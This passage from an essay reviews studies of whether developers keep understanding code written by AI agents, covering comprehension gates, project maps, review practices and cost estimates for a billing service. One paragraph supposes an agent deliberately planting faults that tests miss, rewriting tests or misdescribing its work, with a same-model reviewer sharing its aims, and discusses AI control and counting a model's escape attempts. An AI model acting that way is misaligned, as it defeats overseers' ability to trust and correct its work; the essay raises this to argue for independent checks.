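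Experiments have mostly not found that explanations restore understanding. In the website experiment, agent users saw a summary of each edit and could review the changed lines, but they understood less of their code than chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues had no group that used the agent without summaries, so the summaries may have helped a little. The summaries evidently didn't create much false confidence, because the agent users knew they understood less. In the Copilot experiment reported in *Faster but Not Wiser*, participants who asked for explanations found them too shallow. One of the 15 passed all 13 tests by copying Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension.

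Kaufman and colleagues came closest to measuring people's understanding separately from their feeling of understanding. Some of their assertions came with a plain-language comment that was accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. Overall, the comments didn't make people's judgements more accurate. People who read poor comments made worse judgements than people who read accurate ones, yet they were more confident (4.25 out of 5) than people who had no comment (3.99).

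Explanations can also affect how often people agree with the AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 developers decide whether to accept real code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation. Developers trusted the AI most when it gave a full explanation linked to particular lines, but they agreed with it most often, in 89% of cases, when it gave review comments without that detail. The fuller explanations may have made them question the advice, which would be a reason to provide detail. But neither trust nor agreement shows whether they judged the changes correctly. None of these experiments tested explanations designed to make developers work something out themselves, which some people use to learn.

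### Better agents and second opinions

Those who think developers can safely forget their code can reply that agents will soon make most of these worries obsolete. McCarthy dates the turning point to a model released in October 2024. Before it, he writes, agents' mistakes piled up over long projects until the software collapsed, and afterwards their correct work began to build up instead. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and better ones will make fewer mistakes and may ask about ambiguous requests instead of guessing. But even a highly skilled agent can't know that the bank confirms payments late if nobody has written it down and the agent can't observe it.

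Another reply is that a second AI can check the first. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (Stanford Law School, 2026) objects to StrongDM's method because the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. Testing works partly because the tester has different assumptions from the programmer. If both share the same blind spots, more tests won't remove them.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 changes, and a reviewing model misses a fifth of the mistakes it has enough information to notice. If it has enough information to notice all of them, one faulty change in 100 gets through. If half of the mistakes come from something neither model knows, such as the bank's late confirmations, three get through. A reviewing model from a different company would help with errors in reasoning, but it would know no more about the bank. An engineer who had answered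 the complaints about double charges would know about the late confirmations.

Asking an agent to check its own work may also replace checks by people. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to show whether this pattern holds more widely, and some of them may have been right to delegate the testing.

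### When is it safe to forget?

Some code is not worth understanding. Suppose an engineer needs L hours to understand an agent's change. She expects to return to the code n times and to save s hours each time because she knows it. There is also a probability p that the change contains a fault that only someone who understood it would catch, and that fault would cost C hours of work. Understanding the change is worth the time if

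n·s + p·C > L

A script that exports last month's sales once might take half an hour to understand. Nobody will return to it, so n is 0, and even a 10% chance of a fault that wastes an hour is an expected loss of only six minutes. Understanding the script isn't worth her time. A change to the payment retries might take two hours to understand. If she expects to return to it twice and save an hour each time, and there is a 1% chance of a fault that would lead to 300 hours of work on refunds and complaints, the left side is 2 + 3 = 5 hours, so understanding the change is worth the two hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer can differ between a one-off script and payment code that will be used for years. If the team hands maintenance back to AI, n falls towards zero, and the decision then depends on how much time a fault could waste.

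Human understanding of code was never complete, and this calculation doesn't require it to be. The engineers can forget the code that lays out the invoices and still know the payment code well. This fits Haldar's advice to understand the right layer, though in a billing service that layer sometimes includes a detail as small as one line about a 24-hour wait.

Independent checks lower p. A simulation based on the bank's real records would catch a retry that came too early, even if no engineer remembered the reason for the wait. A simulation that an agent wrote from the same incomplete documents would probably confirm payments on time, so it would miss the fault. C includes more than repair work. In the Stanford piece, the writer asks who is responsible when security software fails and no person wrote or reviewed the code. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect human programmers to remain liable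 for what their agents produce. An engineer who has never read the code is in a poor position to accept that liability.

The calculation assumes that faults are accidental, which isn't justified if the agent itself needs overseeing. An agent trying to get a change through could deliberately introduce a fault that the tests don't cover, rewrite a test or describe its work misleadingly, and a reviewer running on the same model might share its aims. A low fault rate in ordinary work would then be weak evidence about p. Djinnlang's verifier still helps because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty. Henniger and colleagues describe their rule as a strong form of AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model tries to subvert them.

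But the verifier helps only where people can state exactly what the program should compute. Someone could specify that the program counting a model's escape attempts must include every run, and the verifier would then reject the version that skips long ones. Specifying what counts as an attempt is much harder, so the laboratory still needs people who can read that part of the code and judge whether it measures what they think it does.

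## Which practices preserve familiarity, and what do they cost?

People who still have to judge code, such as the program that counts a model's escape attempts, need another way to learn what they used to learn by writing it. Tavantzis and colleagues catalogued the methods that practitioners recommend but left testing them to future research. Researchers have tested a few, in experiments that lasted a few hours at most.

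### Before the agent starts

Some developers write the outline of a change by hand and have the agent fill it in. They choose the functions, the data each one takes and returns, and how the parts connect. To add annual plans, a billing engineer might write the first line of a function that takes a customer and a billing period and returns a charge. Because the billing period is an input, annual customers need no special handling. She would know the structure well enough to judge the next request for a change, which is the third of Naur's abilities, but she might not know how the agent calculates a partial charge.

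The evidence for writing only the outline is indirect. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who wrote most of their code understood it better than those who used an agent, but nobody wrote only the outline, so doing that may preserve most of the benefit or very little. Practitioners also recommend attempting a solution before asking the AI, and regularly coding without it. The latter mainly protects general skill, since the practice code need not be part of the system the engineer oversees.

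Another common recommendation is to keep changes small. One practitioner never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. The billing team might receive the code for annual plans as five pull requests, covering the billing period, prices, mid-month upgrades, refunds and invoice wording. An engineer can understand each one and its purpose, but she could approve all five without knowing what happens to a customer who upgrades on the twelfth and cancels on the fourteenth, because that depends on how three of them interact.

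Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their code better when the agent wrote simpler code. However, none of the experiments assigned some developers to small changes and others to large ones and then compared what they knew.

### While the agent works

A developer who only types requests and accepts results sees the project through a series of chat messages. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map of the project would help. Their tool shows a graph beside the chat, with at most about eight boxes that each represent something the software does. Labelled arrows show how the boxes work together. A language model draws the graph from the code and updates it after each change. Boxes the agent is working on blink, and those it has changed stay highlighted. The developer can open a box to see its features or request a change from there.

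The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers, aged 20 to 30, to the full tool or to the same tool without the graph. Each developer had an agent make three changes to a program that turns marked-up text into web pages, with 15 minutes per change. Each change built on the one before. The developers then answered questions about the project and could still look at the code and, if they had it, the graph.

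Every participant passed all the tests on every task. On the main measure, 16 points' worth of questions about the features they had just built, the median score was 6.0 with the graph and 5.5 without it. Each group of eight earned 44 of a possible 128 points. The questions may have been hard, but both groups had built working features they could only partly explain.

The groups seemed to understand different things. The graph group earned 37 of its 44 points for explaining how components relate and 7 for saying exactly where something is in the code. The other group earned 27 and 17. If this difference is real, the graph helped with the more valuable kind of knowledge, since an engineer can search for a forgotten function but has to read several files to work out how those files depend on each other. The graph shows where a change happened but not why, so it does little for the second ability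 Naur describes, justifying the parts.

The clearest difference was in speed. People without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took only 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues think the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. But they had not planned this comparison and examined many measures, so they treat the result as one that needs retesting.

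Participants mostly used the graph for looking. They typed 43 of their 47 requests into the chat, and the other four all came from one person. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The tasks made that easy, because people could paste the whole description into the chat and wait for the tests to pass. The study also has other limits:

- A language model scored the answers, and no person scored them independently.
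- Participants could consult the code during the test, so it did not measure what they would remember.
- The tool doesn't save the graph between sessions, so the names of the boxes may differ the next time someone opens the project.

An engineer might still see from a map like this that her knowledge is out of date. If an agent moved the payment retries into a shared module, she would find a new arrow to that module, but she would have to open it to learn that the wait between retries had changed.

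An agent could also teach as it works. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. This is the best result for any kind of explanation, and it suggests that the placement of an explanation matters. It doesn't establish what people would remember a month later, or whether they would know anything the code doesn't show, such as how the bank behaves.

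There is less evidence for products designed to teach. Two vendors released learning modes in mid-2025, and according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether they close the gap in understanding. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes a tutor that improved the prompts of 15 professional developers by asking them guiding questions. The trial took place outside the developers' real projects, so it couldn't show whether such a tutor teaches people about their own codebase.

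### Before the merge

A comprehension gate requires someone to show that they understand a change before it enters the codebase. In its simplest form, the author explains in her own words what the change does, how it can fail and why she chose this approach. Some practitioners want at least one person to understand each change fully before release. Others configure the agent to quiz them and block the commit until they can explain the code.

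*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the only trial of such a gate among these studies. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but not React, the framework they had to use. They had up to 90 minutes to build an app for choosing university courses. One group coded by hand, another used an AI freely, and a third used the same AI with a gate. Whenever the AI produced more than a line or so, participants in the third group had to explain the code's logic and how it handled changes to the data the app displays. A second AI graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and gave hints until it reached 3, which took 2.4 attempts on average.

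Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and added a bug to each participant's app. A course would appear on the student's list before the database confirmed it, and the course could disappear when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| | By hand | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build the app | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
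| Score on automatic tests of the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the planted fault | 69% | 23% | 62% |

The gate added about a third to the building time, but its users still finished well ahead of people who coded by hand. Far more of them could also repair their own code. With 26 people in each group, the true difference in the share who could do so is probably between about 15 and 60 percentage points.

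The result probably overstates the gate's benefit, because the gate's standard question was about state updates and the planted fault was in a state update. Of the people who used the gate and repaired the fault, 64% said it was the only reason they knew where to look. Engineers can't know in advance which part of a billing service will fail, so a team's questions won't usually match the next fault as closely. The participants were also learning React, and the gate may have taught them the framework as much as their own app. They repaired their apps immediately after building them, and Sankaranarayanan had designed the gate.

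A gate could preserve all three of Naur's abilities, depending on the questions engineers must answer. Asking how the code works mostly tests reading. Asking a billing engineer why the service waits 24 hours before retrying a payment tests whether she has a reason. If the agent chose the number and she can't justify it, she and her colleagues can decide how long the wait should be while the change is still open. A colleague who knows the reason can judge her answer better than an AI grader can.

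Explaining a change to a colleague also means that two people know it. In a podcast interview, Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, Storey suggests that developers meet to explain what they built, because a ticked box for code review doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code. The day before the interview, while explaining the architecture of her own tool, she had realised that she should have designed part of it differently.

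Some teams require only that a person sign off on AI-assisted code. *Vibe Coding* reports that the Linux kernel project makes contributors label AI-assisted changes and forbids AI agents from signing them off. This makes a person responsible for the code without checking what that person knows about it. The survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* found that reviewers value clear statements of who owns a change, and the paper calls for controlled experiments on whether such statements affect approval.

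Gates also have drawbacks. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 72% of those who had one initially called it annoying or an obstacle. Engineers under pressure could have another agent write their explanations. If managers used the scores to judge individuals, people would have a reason to hide what they didn't know. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring understanding only at the team level.

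### After the merge

Teams can also rebuild understanding later. Some practitioners schedule a walkthrough at the end of each sprint, in which an engineer explains part of the system that agents mostly wrote and answers colleagues' questions. Others rotate responsibility for parts of the system so that everyone can describe the most critical ones. One practitioner suggests picking agent-written files with many recent changes each quarter and checking whether two engineers can explain each file.

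Walkthroughs, audits and rotation are meant to maintain the team's shared understanding, which checks on individual changes can miss. A walkthrough of a whole upgrade, from the customer's click to the invoice, would show the three billing engineers how the five pull requests fit together and remind them who knows about tax. So far, all three practices are supported only by recommendations.

Some practitioners recommend refactoring by hand, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, because nobody can improve code they don't understand. Others have two developers retype a complex generated algorithm together and discuss it as they go. Such work gives an engineer practice in changing the system safely. The 2018 survey by Krüger and colleagues offers some indirect support, since developers felt they knew a file better the more days they had worked on it. Retyping alone may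 mostly help people remember the code's wording.

Architecture decision records are short files that state what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. They preserve reasons that would otherwise be lost, but they don't ensure that anyone on the team knows those reasons. Storey compares a team that understands its project but documents nothing to the unsigned crossroads of her childhood in Ireland, where locals knew who had right of way but drivers from elsewhere did not. A team can also have thorough documentation and still not understand its project. In her view, specifications and documents are not enough unless the team actively works with them.

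In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes her tool for mapping a project. Developers place "waypoints" on the map, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question, then link them and explain each link. A tour is an ordered path through some of the waypoints, with commentary. One might lead from the promise of annual plans to the decision to make the billing period a setting, then to the code and its tests. A version that she and her colleagues built for an earlier programming tool twenty years ago met resistance because keeping the tours up to date took too much work. In the new tool, AI compares recent changes with the map, points out descriptions that no longer match the code, and suggests what to record. The developer writes the explanations, because Storey expects that effort to produce the understanding.

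She reports making more than 20 AI-assisted changes to the tool in one evening, including a separate site and database for each team of students in a course, and recording none of them. The next day, the AI's comparison listed the separate sites and databases first, because they contradicted a decision record she had not updated. A new collaborator reading the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did. She put off the correction for some days and found writing it tedious, but it helped her resume the work weeks later.

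Storey invented the tool and, in this account, is the only person who has tested it. She calls it a proposition and not a validated claim. She plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both, and to measure effort as well as understanding. Her own records fell a day behind after one fast evening, so a team that relies on records alone will probably have many stale ones. She says in the interview that three developers building something closely together may not need to write anything down, although this becomes less true as they forget over time.

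### One month at the billing service

Suppose agents make 60 changes to the billing service in a month, averaging 100 lines each. By hand, each change would take an engineer five hours, including a colleague's review. With an agent, it takes two hours for the instructions, the tests and a quick look at the result, so the agents save 180 of 300 hours. The team treats twelve of the changes as critical because they affect payments, tax or refunds. These numbers and the times in the following table are invented.

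| Practice | Time assumed | All 60 changes | Only the 12 critical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the outline by hand | 30 min per change | 30 h | 6 h |
| Studying the change, then explaining it to a colleague | 45 min of study, then 15 min for both people | 75 h | 15 h |
| Recording decisions | 15 min per change | 15 h | 3 h |
| Walkthroughs with all three engineers | An hour a week, or an hour a month for critical code | 12 h | 3 h |
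| Refactoring by hand | 4 hours per engineer, or 1 for critical code | 12 h | 3 h |
| Total | | 144 h | 30 h |

Keeping people familiar with everything would take four-fifths of the time that agents save, while keeping them familiar with only the critical changes would take a sixth. More than half of the time needed to cover everything would go to studying and explaining changes. Typing the explanation to an AI would take less time but wouldn't teach a colleague anything.

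The team also loses time later on code it doesn't understand. The assumed loss for each critical change is the five hours already estimated for the payment retries, with two hours for relearning and three for a 1% chance of a 300-hour fault. For each of the other 48 changes, the assumed loss is 0.7 hours, with half an hour for relearning and the rest for a 1% chance of a 20-hour fault. The next table adds these losses to the hours spent on the work and the practices, on the generous assumption that the practices prevent the losses completely.

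| Situation | By hand | Agents, no practices | Agents, critical parts only | Agents, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service as described | 300 h | 214 h | 184 h | 264 h |
| Engineers return to each ordinary change three times and lose an hour each time | 300 h | 334 h | 304 h | 264 h |
| Prototype that the company soon throws away, with only the 1% chance of a 20-hour fault | 300 h | 132 h | 160 h | 264 h |

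In the first case, only the critical parts are worth knowing. In the second, the whole system is worth knowing because engineers keep coming back to ordinary code. Using agents there without any of these practices takes longer than coding by hand, so agents save time only if the team spends much of the saving on understanding the code. For the prototype, none of the practices is worth the effort. If the practices take this much time, they are worth using when not understanding a change would lose the team more than about two and a half hours.

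Practices that work only partly are harder to justify. For the critical changes, the team spends 30 hours to prevent losses of up to 60, so the practices must prevent at least half of those losses to break even. Extending them to the whole system in the second case takes another 114 hours to prevent up to 154, so they must prevent about three-quarters. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, the gate closed about five-sixths of the gap between free use of AI and coding by hand, but the trial measured this within a single session and used a question that fitted the fault.

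The average savings are also spread unevenly across months. More than half of the expected loss on critical changes comes from the rare 300-hour fault, and with twelve such changes a month, a fault like this would get through in about one month in nine. In the other eight, the team spends 30 hours on the practices and saves 24. A manager who compared the two each month would probably cancel the walkthroughs. Storey notes that rebuilding understanding can feel expensive and easy to defer under pressure to move quickly.

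Many developers already sort code in this way. Some participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues accepted a weaker understanding of code that was simple, non-critical or easy to check. One practitioner in the review says people should keep strong ownership of authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations. According to *Vibe Coding*, Amazon required two-person review and a formal documentation and approval step for 90 days for changes to around 335 critical systems. Amazon did this because of safety concerns about code, and the review does not report how the process affected the engineers' understanding.

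If a team requires an explanation and a walkthrough only for critical changes, someone has to know which changes are critical. If an agent has moved the payment retries into a shared module that also resends failed emails, a request to resend emails sooner looks ordinary. The engineer who handles it may skip both steps, and the change may also shorten the wait before payments are retried. To recognize the change as critical, she would have to know that payments and emails share the module.
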